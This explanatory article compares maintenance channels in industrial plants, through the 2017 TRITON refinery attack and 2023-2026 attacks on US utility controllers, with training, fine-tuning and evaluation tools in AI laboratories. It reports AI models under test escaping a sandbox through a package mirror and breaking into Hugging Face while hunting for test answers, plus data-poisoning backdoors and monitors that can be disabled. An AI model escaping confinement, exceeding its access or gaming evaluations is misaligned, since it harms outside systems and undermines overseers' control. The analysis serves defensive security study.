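# Maintenance, evaluation and fine-tuning tools as routes into frontier AI systems

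## Maintenance channels in plants and in AI laboratories

A maintenance channel is any tool or connection that people use to program, update, diagnose or test a system, as opposed to using it for its normal purpose. Examples include the laptop an engineer uses to load a new program into a pump controller and the remote connection a manufacturer uses to check a turbine it has sold. In artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories, maintenance channels include the software that trains a model, the service that adjusts it after training, and the tools that test it before release. Plant operators and chatbot customers use narrower routes, which rarely let them change how the system itself behaves.

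Both kinds of channel have let intruders in. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi refinery with a tool that imitated the engineers' own programming connection (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022, *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*). In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment through the server that supplied it with software, and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Industrial engineers have faced this problem for longer, which raises the question of how much of what they learned applies to AI laboratories.

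### The industrial parts

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small industrial computer that runs machinery such as pumps and valves. It repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. MITRE's *Assets*, a catalogue of industrial equipment from a US non-profit research organisation, notes that PLCs have distinct operating modes, which determine when someone can program them. Some controllers have a physical mode switch that blocks remote reprogramming when an engineer sets it to "run". On others, according to MITRE's companion list of attack techniques, software can also change the mode, which makes the protection weaker.

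Engineers load programs into PLCs from an engineering workstation, usually an ordinary desktop or laptop with the manufacturer's programming software installed. They carry some of these machines from device to device. The engineer edits a project file, which holds the PLC's program and configuration settings, and sends it to the controller. A full replacement typically requires stopping the controller, but engineers can load smaller edits while the machinery runs.

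A safety instrumented system is a separate set of controllers that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. The 2023 guide to industrial security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as sensors, logic and actuators that bring the process to a safe state once a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure there does not disable it. Plants used to keep the two physically apart, but some newer products let them communicate, and a few combine both in one device from one vendor. The safety controller is itself programmable, so it has a maintenance channel too.

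### The AI parts

Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and permissions that produce the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Cloud companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which customers upload examples and get an altered model back.

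An evaluation harness gives a model test tasks, runs its actions and scores the results. Since current models write and run code as well as answering questions, the harness puts them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine whatever runs inside it. A sandbox needs tools to be useful. The one described in OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion had a command line, a programming language, a browser and a way to install packages, the bundles of ready-made code on which most software depends. To keep test machines from fetching packages from the public internet, OpenAI ran a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies. The mirror sits on the sandbox's boundary because it must be reachable from inside and must get its packages from outside.

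Fine-tuning is the tool most like reprogramming a controller. An evaluation harness is not meant to change the weights, but it has permission to run an unreleased model and it executes code that no human has read. At OpenAI, the same internal service provided environments for both training and evaluation, so testing the model and changing it were less separate than those two names suggest.

### Why attackers value these channels

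The most obvious reason to target maintenance tools is that they give an attacker more control than ordinary access does. A plant operator can adjust a set point, but someone at the engineering workstation can rewrite the logic that decides what the set point does. MITRE adds that an attacker may prefer editing a running program to replacing it, because the process never stops and so nobody has a reason to check. The difference in control between users and maintainers is at least as large for AI models. A customer's prompt affects one conversation, while a change to the training data affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. Even a small change can be enough. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in models of 600 million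 to 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can attempt this by putting malicious text on public web pages and hoping that the developer collects it. Someone with access to the later, mostly private stages of training can read the filtering code first and write data that passes it.

Maintenance traffic also looks legitimate, because most of it is. An intruder with a valid account can skip malware and send ordinary commands for a bad purpose. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from five US agencies, describes attackers who used AI to write scripts and disguised them as monitoring tools. The agencies tell defenders to look mostly for circumstantial signs, such as a change outside the agreed maintenance hours, a new configuration with no work order, or a connection from a machine that no engineer uses for programming.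 None of these is visible in the command itself. An AI laboratory faces the same difficulty, because jobs there routinely read checkpoints and a thief could steal one by running the same kind of job.

Maintenance often requires people to switch protections off. Some protective relays, the devices that guard electrical equipment against faults, stop monitoring while they accept new firmware (their built-in software), and MITRE lists deliberately triggering this update mode as a separate attack. OpenAI runs certain cybersecurity tests without its production classifiers, the programs that screen a model's activity and block dangerous uses. It has a good reason, since tests with the classifiers on would measure the classifiers as much as the model, but this means a model shows its full hacking ability in the setting with the fewest filters.

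Finally, outside firms often have access. Industrial equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and NIST observes that support usually comes from a single vendor, which also tends to make the software changes. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, accepts that third parties will take part in design, integration and upkeep, and advises owners to open connections only when someone needs them. NSA and its partner agencies warn that a contractor's remote access may leave controllers exposed without the owner realising it. In a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training institute, 22% of organisations had suffered an industrial security incident in the past year, and half of those incidents began with external connectivity or remote access. That category is broader than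 vendor access, so the survey does not show how many incidents came through a supplier. Suppliers are attractive targets because, as SANS notes elsewhere, compromising one can give an attacker leverage over dozens of plants.

AI laboratories give outside firms access more for testing than for repair. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for it, had misconfigured an environment so that models could reach the public internet. Two staff members of METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the July intrusion. The risks of the two arrangements differ because Irregular had custody of a test environment, while METR's investigators had access to people and records inside the company.

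### Proposed counterparts

Comparisons between plants and AI laboratories have already been sketched. Banerjee and Aarne cite the refinery attack as a precedent for what states might one day do to AI systems, but they compare motive and strategic importance, while the table compares equipment and roles. The table's pairings are hypotheses, and some look stronger than others.

| In a plant | In an AI laboratory | Reason for the pairing |
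|---|---|---|
| Engineering workstation | Researcher's machine | An ordinary computer with unusual permissions |
| Project file | Checkpoint | The stored form of what the system will do |
| Vendor update | Software package | Code from outside that insiders install on trust |
| Service contractor | Outside evaluator | A separate firm with privileged access |
| Safety controller | Classifiers and monitors around a model | A separate layer meant to stop dangerous behaviour |

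The workstation pairing is probably the safest, but even there, project files and checkpoints differ in a way that matters for defence. An engineer can compare a project file with a trusted copy and read what changed. A developer can fingerprint a checkpoint and learn that something changed, but cannot tell from the weights what the change will do. Banerjee and Aarne add that fingerprinting works for a finished model but much less well during training, when the weights change at every step and there is no stable reference. It would also miss poisoned data, because the laboratory's own pipeline would have produced the bad weights and recorded them as authentic.

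Industrial plants install vendor updates more slowly than AI agents can install packages. NIST expects both the vendor and the plant owner to test an industrial update thoroughly, and owners may schedule the necessary outage weeks ahead. This delay leaves known vulnerabilities open for a long time, but it also gives people a chance to notice a bad update. An AI agent can install a package in the middle of a task, with no such delay.

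The comparison in the last row is the weakest. A safety controller acts on a physical measurement such as pressure, and engineers have defined a safe state for that process in advance. A classifier makes a statistical judgement about the meaning of text or code, and it can produce both false positives and false negatives. Stopping a test run could reasonably count as an AI system's "safe state", but it does nothing about weights that have already been copied out of the laboratory.

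### Harms and intruders

An intruder in a maintenance channel can steal something, alter something, or remove a safeguard. MITRE's catalogue has separate industrial entries for these, called theft of operational information, modify program, and loss of safety. A single campaign can do all three. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) describes attackers who copied project files, changed the logic in them, and disabled shutdown and alarm functions.

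Theft from a plant is often preparation for later disruption. NSA and its partners, for example, interpret the current spying on Siemens controllers as groundwork for it. In an AI laboratory, stealing the weights can be the whole objective, because the thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions.

Banerjee and Aarne say that alteration has had less attention in AI than theft. They found no framework for it comparable to the one for protecting weights from RAND, a research institute. They think crude tampering with weights is fairly easy to spot, because developers log a model's error rate at each checkpoint and damage makes it jump. They worry more that an attacker could train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the real one. Loss of a safeguard is harder to see than either. If someone replaces a good data filter with a poor one, or silences a monitor, everything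 keeps working normally until a problem arises that the safeguard should catch.

Intruders also fall into three groups (outsiders, insiders and contractors), based on who starts the intrusion rather than whose password is used. Outsiders range from state intelligence services to lone hackers. Insiders and contractors start with permission and exceed it. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with AI models and insiders moderately likely to do so. They treat executives as a special case because senior people can override the controls that bind everyone else.

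The remaining kind is the model under test, which has no equivalent in a plant because a PLC does not try to obtain an engineer's password. Banerjee and Aarne included misaligned AI agents among their threats, but judged that current models probably could not yet sabotage the training of a successor. The July intrusion does not settle that question, because the models were looking for test answers. It does show that a model can become an intruder without any larger plan. OpenAI describes the episode as a by-product of the models trying to solve their assigned tasks. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

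NCSC advises plants to have all connections start from inside and go outward, so that nothing is left open to connections from outside. For a sandbox containing a capable model, outbound connections are the main danger, because the model could use them to reach outside systems. A laboratory that copied the industrial rule without adjusting it would block inbound connections but still allow outbound ones.

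### What it means for a control to transfer

Whether an industrial control transferred to AI laboratories depends on whether the laboratories adopted it, whether it was in force when an incident occurred, and whether it worked.

Adoption means that a laboratory uses the control, whether it borrowed the idea from industry or arrived at it independently. A recommendation does not count, because it is not evidence that any laboratory follows it. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, recommend that laboratories sign checkpoints cryptographically and require more than one person's approval before a model goes into service.

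A control can exist without being in use. Jeffries and colleagues report that the refinery's owner had left the safety controllers open to programming, although the controllers' operating modes offered a way to prevent this. OpenAI's production classifiers also existed but were deliberately left out of the July tests. Neither episode shows that the control would have failed had it been in use.

A control held if it stopped the intruder or contained the damage on the route it was meant to guard. OpenAI's package mirror, which was in use in July as a substitute for direct internet access, did not hold. If a control was in force but no intruder is known to have tested it, the answer to the last question is "unknown", however good the design looks. The middle question may be the hardest to answer from public sources, because companies announce controls when they introduce them but, outside incident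 reports, seldom publish whether a control was switched on in a given week.

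## TRITON: an attack on a refinery's safety controllers, 2017

TRITON is malware that attackers used in 2017 to tamper with the safety controllers of a Saudi oil refinery. It triggered two emergency shutdowns in about two months but did no physical damage. The security companies FireEye and Dragos named it TRITON and TRISIS respectively, and the US government called it HatMan. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) counts it as the fifth publicly known piece of malware built for industrial control systems and the first to target a safety instrumented system. Stuxnet, the earliest of the five, had damaged Iranian centrifuges by altering controller code.

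US prosecutors have not named the refinery. In 2019 E&E News identified it as Petro Rabigh, a large Red Sea complex that Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical launched as a joint venture. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), funded by the US Department of Energy, also names Petro Rabigh, but Jeffries and colleagues wrote later that year that nobody had identified the victim with confidence.

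### The route to the safety controllers

It is unclear how long the attackers were inside before they reached the safety system. Jeffries and colleagues, citing FireEye's incident-response arm Mandiant, say they had been on the corporate network for at least a year. Idaho National Laboratory says only that they got in by May 2017, and the US indictment's account also begins that month. The one-year figure may belong to a different victim. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team of the EU institutions, summarised a FireEye report on a second facility where the same group had spent almost a year before reaching the safety workstation. The attackers could still have entered Petro Rabigh before May 2017, but the one-year figure is the least certain part of the chronology.

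The attackers first got in through a badly configured firewall, according to both E&E News and Idaho National Laboratory. The refinery had a buffer zone between its office and plant networks, with a firewall in the right place, but the poor configuration let them through. They moved from the office network to a historian, a server that stores a plant's operating data. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* describes how they used that server and stolen credentials to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. Idaho National Laboratory dates this to around 29 May.

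On the workstation, TRITON posed as the vendor's program for analysing the safety controllers' logs, so anyone checking which programs were running would have seen a familiar name. Its network traffic would have looked much like an engineer's because it used the vendor's programming protocol.

The controllers were Triconex units made by Schneider Electric, a French industrial supplier. A physical key set each controller's mode, and the attackers found that the refinery was running some of them with the key set to "program". On 2 June they loaded an early version of TRITON onto one of these controllers. The controller detected a fault within minutes and shut the refinery down.

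### The missed diagnosis

Schneider's specialists arrived quickly, ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. The engineers concluded that a mechanical failure was the cause, and the refinery restarted after a week. CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers* reports that Schneider's own technicians at first mistook the disguised malicious code for everyday equipment-management software.

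Idaho National Laboratory reports that refinery operators saw alarms on their screens showing controllers in program mode, but dismissed the alarms because procedures only required operators to acknowledge them once a day.

The attackers therefore had two more months, during which they stole more credentials, revised the malware and loaded the new version onto another controller in program mode. It spread from there to other controllers within hours. By the second emergency shutdown, on the evening of 4 August, at least six controllers carried the malware. Jeffries and colleagues note that the refinery consulted cybersecurity specialists only after these repeated failures.

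This time Saudi Aramco sent a team, which at first could not rule out an insider. The team found the TRITON files along with much other malware, and Petro Rabigh then hired FireEye. The attackers tried to keep their access. They deleted their tools from the engineering workstations, and when the refinery added a second login step, they altered account records so that they would receive the codes. Some weeks later, according to the indictment, they searched a file server for records of how the refinery had responded to the shutdown.

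The August outage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000 and describes a complete shutdown of the facility. Those two claims are hard to reconcile with the annual sales E&E News reports, which are more than $9 billion, or roughly $25 million a day. E&E News also reports that only part of the complex went offline, which would explain some of the gap.

### The permissions that made it possible

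Jeffries and colleagues blame the owner for not properly separating the safety network, as well as for the open controllers. If there had been no path from the office network, the attackers could not have used the open controllers remotely, and if the keys had been set to "run", the controllers would not have accepted new programs even when the attackers reached them.

Connecting the safety system to the rest of the plant was not unusual. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (2018), by two analysts at the consultancy ARC, points out that the safety standards of the time allowed both systems on one network. Dragos explains that connecting them reduces wiring and support costs and lets operators see the safety system's sensor readings on their normal screens. A firewall that lets readings out but no programming in would keep most of this benefit.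 Engineers would have to walk to the safety workstation to change anything, but that seems a modest inconvenience because safety programs should seldom change.

The key left in program mode is harder to explain, since turning it back takes almost no effort. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the first report on the malware from the US government's response team for industrial systems, recommended using program mode only when necessary, but noted that some plants reprogram their safety systems fairly often. One line in Idaho National Laboratory's study says the attackers put a key into program mode in August. Dragos, E&E News and the indictment all describe keys that were already in that mode, and a remote intruder could hardly have turned a physical key.

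The controllers also had very little protection besides the key. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a later edition of the same government analysis, notes that the programming protocol required no authentication. Newer Triconex models check a digital certificate before they accept a program, but CISA considers this a stopgap because the certificate is stored on the programming workstation, and an attacker who controls that machine could use it.

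### Whether TRITON exploited a flaw in the product

Early and later accounts contradict each other on whether the malware exploited a vulnerability in the controllers. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that it "leverages no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric products". Later government reports describe a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' firmware, which the malware used to gain the highest level of privilege.

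The difference comes mostly from which parts of the malware each had. Dragos had the main program but not two files that the program loaded onto the controller, and it acknowledged that it therefore could not determine the attack's precise effect. ICS-CERT, reporting five days later, had those files. It could see that they changed the firmware running in the controller's memory, but it was still researching how some of the steps worked. It was also working with Schneider, which made the controllers and could help test the malware on them. That joint investigation led to a new edition the following April, which covered the newly reported flaws. Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Updates HatMan Attack Report* (2018) describes that edition as close to a complete rewrite. CISA's 2019 edition locates the exploit in one of the separately loaded files, which appear to be the ones Dragos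 lacked.

Jeffries and colleagues also describe the flaw, but they cite CISA for it, so their account is not independent evidence. The government's finding is still much better supported than Dragos's claim, which Dragos should have limited to the files it had seen.

Dragos was still right about the first step. The attackers needed no flaw to load a program onto a controller in program mode, because that mode is designed to accept programs. They needed the flaw to take over the firmware, after which they could change the controller's code with the key in any position. Turning every key to "run" after the infection would not have locked them out, although a full reset would have erased the implant from memory.

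### Attribution

Iran was an early suspect, partly because investigators found signs that a group linked to its government had probed the refinery's networks. In October 2018 FireEye instead tied the intrusion to a state-owned research institute in Moscow, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics. Someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about TRITON, and one of the intruders' tools contained an online handle that led to a person there. FireEye said it had high confidence in the link but no specific evidence that the institute had built TRITON.

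The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020. In March 2022 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer who worked there. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the indictment alleges that Gladkikh and others designed the malware so that the refinery could run unsafely while appearing normal, and that in 2018 they tried and failed to break into a US company that owned similar refineries. The announcement stresses that Gladkikh is presumed innocent. CISA, FBI and DOE's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), published the same day, attributes the attack, without that reservation, to Russian actors with ties to the institute.

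The attackers' motive is less clear than their identity. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and some observers told E&E News that Petro Rabigh may simply have been a convenient place to practise.

### What investigators recommended

In guidance that Dragos reprinted, Schneider advised owners to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers and programming terminals in cabinets, and never leave a controller in program mode. Schneider also recommended displaying an alarm whenever a key was in the program position. Petro Rabigh's operators had such alarms and ignored them. People soon stop noticing an alarm that stays on for weeks while nothing goes wrong, so this recommendation probably does little unless someone is also responsible for finding out why the key is turned.

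CISA, FBI and DOE urged energy companies to install Schneider's patch, use one-way links where possible, and allow only approved programs on engineering workstations. They also advised companies to keep vendors' devices off the control network and to practise running critical functions by hand. Jeffries and colleagues emphasise diagnosis more. They want operators to learn to recognise when a system fault may be an attack, and owners to arrange outside help in advance. This advice requires no new equipment and, given what happened in June, may be the most valuable.

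Idaho National Laboratory tried to estimate how much earlier the refinery could have detected the attack. It listed 41 signs that the attackers' activity could have produced before the August shutdown and judged 14 of them relatively easy to notice, such as remote logins at odd hours. It argues that if staff had noticed these, they could have understood the attack in under ten days. The analysts had the benefit of hindsight and knew which signs mattered, so their estimate is better read as an upper bound on what good monitoring could have done.

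### Was the shutdown a success for the defence?

The shutdown was almost certainly not what the attackers wanted. Mandiant concluded, with only moderate confidence, that they "inadvertently" stopped the plant while developing the ability to cause physical damage, according to a passage quoted by Security Affairs. Dragos had pointed out that stopping a plant is the easiest use of access to its safety system, and that doubt about whether the system still works can keep the plant closed for longer. But the ARC analysts reply that an attacker who only wants a shutdown can cause one more easily through the ordinary control system. The attackers' behaviour is also consistent with a mistake. They came back with a revised version after the June shutdown, and people close to the investigation told E&E News that the aim was to keep access and wait.

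The defence deserves some credit for the shutdown because it turned the attackers' mistake into a safe stop. A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on each result, so that one faulty processor cannot cause a wrong decision. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the controllers shut down when the program code failed a validation check between these processors. Engineers included this redundancy to catch hardware faults such as a flipped bit in memory. It also caught badly written malware, apparently because the check failed in the same way whether malware or a hardware fault had corrupted the program.

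That protection might not hold against a better attacker. The malware's developers built it to disable a different check, which would have detected altered firmware, so they had already planned for part of the controller's self-monitoring. CISA later repaired known bugs in the malicious code and used it to run arbitrary instructions on a Triconex controller. This does not prove that a corrected TRITON would have passed every check at the refinery, but defenders cannot rely on the next version containing the same errors.

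The fail-safe design worked, in that it was in force and put the process in a safe state before anyone could exploit a disabled safety system. It did not remove the attackers or reveal their presence. They lost one infected controller in the June shutdown but kept the rest of their access.

E&E News' account of the August shutdown says that engineers in the control room saw nothing out of the ordinary, though it and some other accounts describe the shutdown as preventing a gas release or an explosion. ICS-CERT explains that tampering with a safety system does not by itself make a healthy process misbehave. An explosion would have needed a second failure, accidental or deliberate. CISA thought it very likely that the attackers had developed another component to disrupt the process at the same time, but it had not found one.

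### Safeguards in software and safeguards in steel

Petro Rabigh's safety controllers were separate from the devices that ran the process, but this did not help once the attackers held a workstation that could reprogram the controllers. AI laboratories have a similar weakness wherever a safeguard is software. Someone has to retrain a classifier, adjust its thresholds and sometimes switch it off, as OpenAI did for its July 2026 tests. Anyone who takes over an account or machine with permission to make these changes can weaken the safeguard without touching the model it protects. A laboratory should therefore ask who can change a monitor, and from where, as well as whether the monitor runs separately from the model.

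Refineries can also use a kind of protection that AI laboratories do not have. Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical barriers alongside digital ones, including pressure relief valves, dikes that contain spilled material, and distance between dangerous equipment and people. A simple relief valve opens when pressure overcomes a spring, so an intruder on the network cannot reprogram it. Dragos expected such layers to limit the worst damage in most cases, even if attackers defeated the safety controllers.

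An AI laboratory has no exact equivalent of a mechanical device that pressure can trip on its own, because a harmful output or a stolen checkpoint creates no such physical force. Staff can cut the power to a machine or unplug its network cable, and a remote attacker cannot undo either, but a person or a program first has to recognise that something is wrong. At Petro Rabigh in June 2017, the specialists did not recognise the attack even though they had the infected controller in their laboratory.

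## Programmable controllers in US utilities, 2023 to 2026

At many US utilities, anyone could reach the controllers directly from the internet, whereas the attackers at Petro Rabigh had to cross an office network and a plant network before they could reprogram one. Attackers whom US agencies link to Iran exploited this direct access at water, energy and local government sites in 2023 and again in 2026. In the 2026 campaign, they connected using the manufacturers' programming software.

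### The Unitronics attacks

In the first wave of attacks, between November 2023 and January 2024, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 controllers in the United States made by Unitronics, an Israeli manufacturer. At least 34 of them belonged to water and wastewater systems. The compromised controllers had the factory password or no password. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) links the group to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

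The attackers erased each controller's program and loaded one with no inputs or outputs, so the controller could not read its sensors or run its equipment. They also changed settings to keep the owners' engineers from reconnecting and covered the operators' screens with an anti-Israel message. At Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, they reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*.

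Anyone who looked at the screen could see that something was wrong, which presumably suited a group that wanted publicity. CISA notes that several attacks the group claimed in Israel never happened. Although the signs were easy to see, US agencies wrote in July 2026 that they were still finding the malicious code from this wave.

### The campaign of 2026

In the joint advisory AA26-097A, first published on 7 April 2026 and expanded on 22 July, the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury report that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting programmable logic controllers since at least March. The victims were in water and wastewater, energy, and government services, a category that includes local municipalities. The agencies think the group stepped up its attacks because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

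The attackers rented servers from hosting companies, ran the manufacturers' programming software on them, and connected to controllers that their owners had misconfigured and left exposed. If a controller does not check who is connecting, the software works as well from a rented server as from the utility's own laptop. The agencies say they are not highlighting any new vulnerability in the products.

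In April the agencies had seen the attackers copy project files and falsify the data on operators' displays. The only manufacturer they could name with confidence was Rockwell Automation, a US company. The July update added controllers from Schneider Electric and Siemens, and reported that the attackers had also changed and deleted program logic. It is unclear whether the attackers had become more aggressive since April or investigators had found more of their activity.

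The advisory calls the 2023 attacks "similar" but does not say that the same group was responsible for both. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the recent activity to CyberAv3ngers. Citing that report, Geller writes in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) that the group also targeted Britain and has moved on to sabotaging "computers used for safety processes".

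That phrase could suggest safety controllers like those at Petro Rabigh, but the models in the US advisory are general-purpose PLCs. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that Unit 42 also took its account of rewritten safety logic from CISA reporting. The November report therefore adds another country to the known targets, but is not independent evidence of tampering with safety functions.

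### The altered project file

The agencies say that the attackers used configuration software to load a malicious project file onto a PLC at an unnamed US victim. The file kept the ladder logic (a common language for PLC programs) that downstream equipment needed to work, but added logic that overrode the instructions for keeping the process within safe limits.

The advisory does not identify the process, but such a change could work like this in a water tank. The program might start a pump when the tank is low, stop it when the tank is full, and separately cut the power if the level passes a safety limit. If someone overrode only the last instruction, the tank would fill and empty as usual, and the change would matter only when a sensor or valve failed and the level kept rising, perhaps years later.

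This makes the alteration much harder to notice than the blank programs of 2023. Operators confirm every day that the normal functions work, but they rarely have a reason to test the limits. The traffic can also pass for authorised work, as IntelFusions notes in its summary of Unit 42's findings.

A quick read of the program might miss the change. In July the agencies added guidance on Add-On Instructions, which are blocks of code that engineers write once and reuse throughout a Rockwell program. The attackers had modified some of these. An engineer who checks only the main program would see it call the same block as before, even if the code inside the block had changed. The advisory does not say whether the attackers hid the override this way at the victim it describes. It warns that a backup may contain malicious logic too, in which case comparing the program with the backup would reveal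 nothing.

It does not say how that victim found the change either. A later alert, the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), mentions an organisation that noticed its ladder logic differed across several sites and then reported modified project files. This kind of comparison requires several similar sites, such as a utility's pumping stations, so it would not help a town with a single treatment plant.

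### What operators lost with the alarms

The attackers disabled functions that included alarms, which alert operators to act, and automatic shutdowns, which work without an operator. With both disabled, according to the advisory, a system could become unsafe without the operators being warned.

Operators could still watch their screens, but the attackers had falsified displays in this campaign too. "Operators see normal displays. No alerts fire", Kurt Gaudette of Dragos says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). Where the attackers had tampered with both displays and alerts, operators would have had to rely on a gauge reading on site, a laboratory test of the water, or a customer complaint. These checks are slow, and many pumping stations have no permanent staff.

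This was easier because the shutdown and alarm logic in the utilities' project files was part of the program that the attackers were already editing, so they could remove it without further access. The refinery, by contrast, had separate safety controllers, and one of their internal checks stopped the plant when the malware malfunctioned. Putting everything on one controller is cheaper for a small utility, but it lets anyone who can change the process also change its protection.

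The advisory reports operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases. It gives no example of a disabled alarm or shutdown leading to physical damage or injury.

### The July attacks on water systems

Four days after the agencies updated their advisory, a more visible series of attacks began. On 26 and 27 July, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (Vicens, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, 2026). The city of Braham's treatment plant went offline temporarily (MPR News, *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems*, 2026). Most of the other towns may have had less trouble, since the state's IT agency said it counted a system as affected once investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not the water supply suffered (Fortune, 2026).

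By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. Michigan counted nine affected systems but said all were operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). CISA later put the national total for July at more than 100 exposed systems, a figure quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. One utility can own several systems, so the number of utilities may be smaller.

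The attackers mostly used cruder methods than altering the project file. They changed passwords and network settings on older Rockwell controllers, which locked operators out and disconnected the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

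The FBI found that the consequences depended on what each PLC did and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. A utility could keep pumping if it lost a controller used only for monitoring, but if it lost control of its pumps, it needed people who still knew how to work them manually.

The attackers' identity is uncertain. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was the likely culprit in Minnesota but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while President Trump dismissed the idea and blamed the state government. The FBI named nobody in its alert. The security company LevelBlue (2026) treats the summer's incidents as at least two closely related sets of activity. The similarity to the earlier campaign is some evidence of a link, but many of the controllers had weak passwords or none, so other groups could have used the same methods.

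The victims noticed these attacks because their controllers stopped responding to them. Program changes that cause no obvious disruption are much less likely to appear in the published totals, because a utility finds them only if it looks for them.

### Service providers and hidden connections

Many smaller utilities pay an outside firm, known as an integrator, to set up their controllers, and some also pay for remote monitoring and maintenance. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury warn that some of these providers depend on internet connections to do their work but may not know that attackers are targeting them. The agencies want owners to contact their providers directly.

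The agencies' most urgent advice is to disconnect PLCs from the public internet, but an owner who does only that may cut off the firm that would have noticed a failing pump. The advisory therefore recommends sending remote access through a gateway, which can require a second proof of identity even when the PLC cannot. The firm can then keep working remotely, but someone has to pay for the gateway and maintain it.

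Owners may also not know that a connection exists. CISA warned that attackers were reaching controllers through cellular modems that operators, vendors or integrators had installed, possibly without documenting them. Routine scans can miss these modems, perhaps because they use a mobile carrier's network rather than the utility's own. CISA advised even utilities with mature security programmes to check for them. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes the guidance CISA published in August to help owners find exposed equipment.

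The FBI found that third parties had supplied similar network arrangements to several of the July victims, and noted that a method that works against one customer may work against others. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that contractors were leaving default credentials and weak passwords in place. These practices might help explain how attackers reached so many Minnesota systems in two days, though the FBI's alert does not name the states or the contractors.

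*CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, says utilities may need their integrators' help to take controllers off the internet. A small town may therefore have to rely on the same firm that exposed its controllers.

The agencies hold manufacturers ultimately responsible and say they should ship products with safe settings and not charge extra for basic security. This would help with new controllers but do less for those already installed, which may stay in service for another decade. Regulation has also made little progress. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to introduce cybersecurity audits for water utilities in 2023, but dropped the effort after industry groups and three states sued. Braham's mayor complains that states order upgrades without paying for them. *What we know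 so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that support for both stricter oversight and more funding grew after the summer's attacks.

### Compared with the refinery attack

A WaterISAC analyst quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer considered the tactics used against the utilities unsophisticated. The attackers did not need to write their own malware, find an unknown flaw in controller firmware, or spend months inside one company's networks, all of which TRITON's developers did.

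However, the attackers did prepare. According to IntelFusions, Unit 42 found that they had spent 18 months building and rotating a fleet of rented servers, and had leased some of them more than two years before the government's advisory. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) also describes the attacks on water systems as months in the making. These servers could be used against any exposed controller, whereas much of the work on TRITON was specific to one type of safety controller. The altered project file is a partial exception, because overriding particular safety limits while leaving the rest intact takes some understanding of the process. The campaign as a whole can fairly be described as less skilled, but that description perhaps doesn't fit whoever wrote the file.

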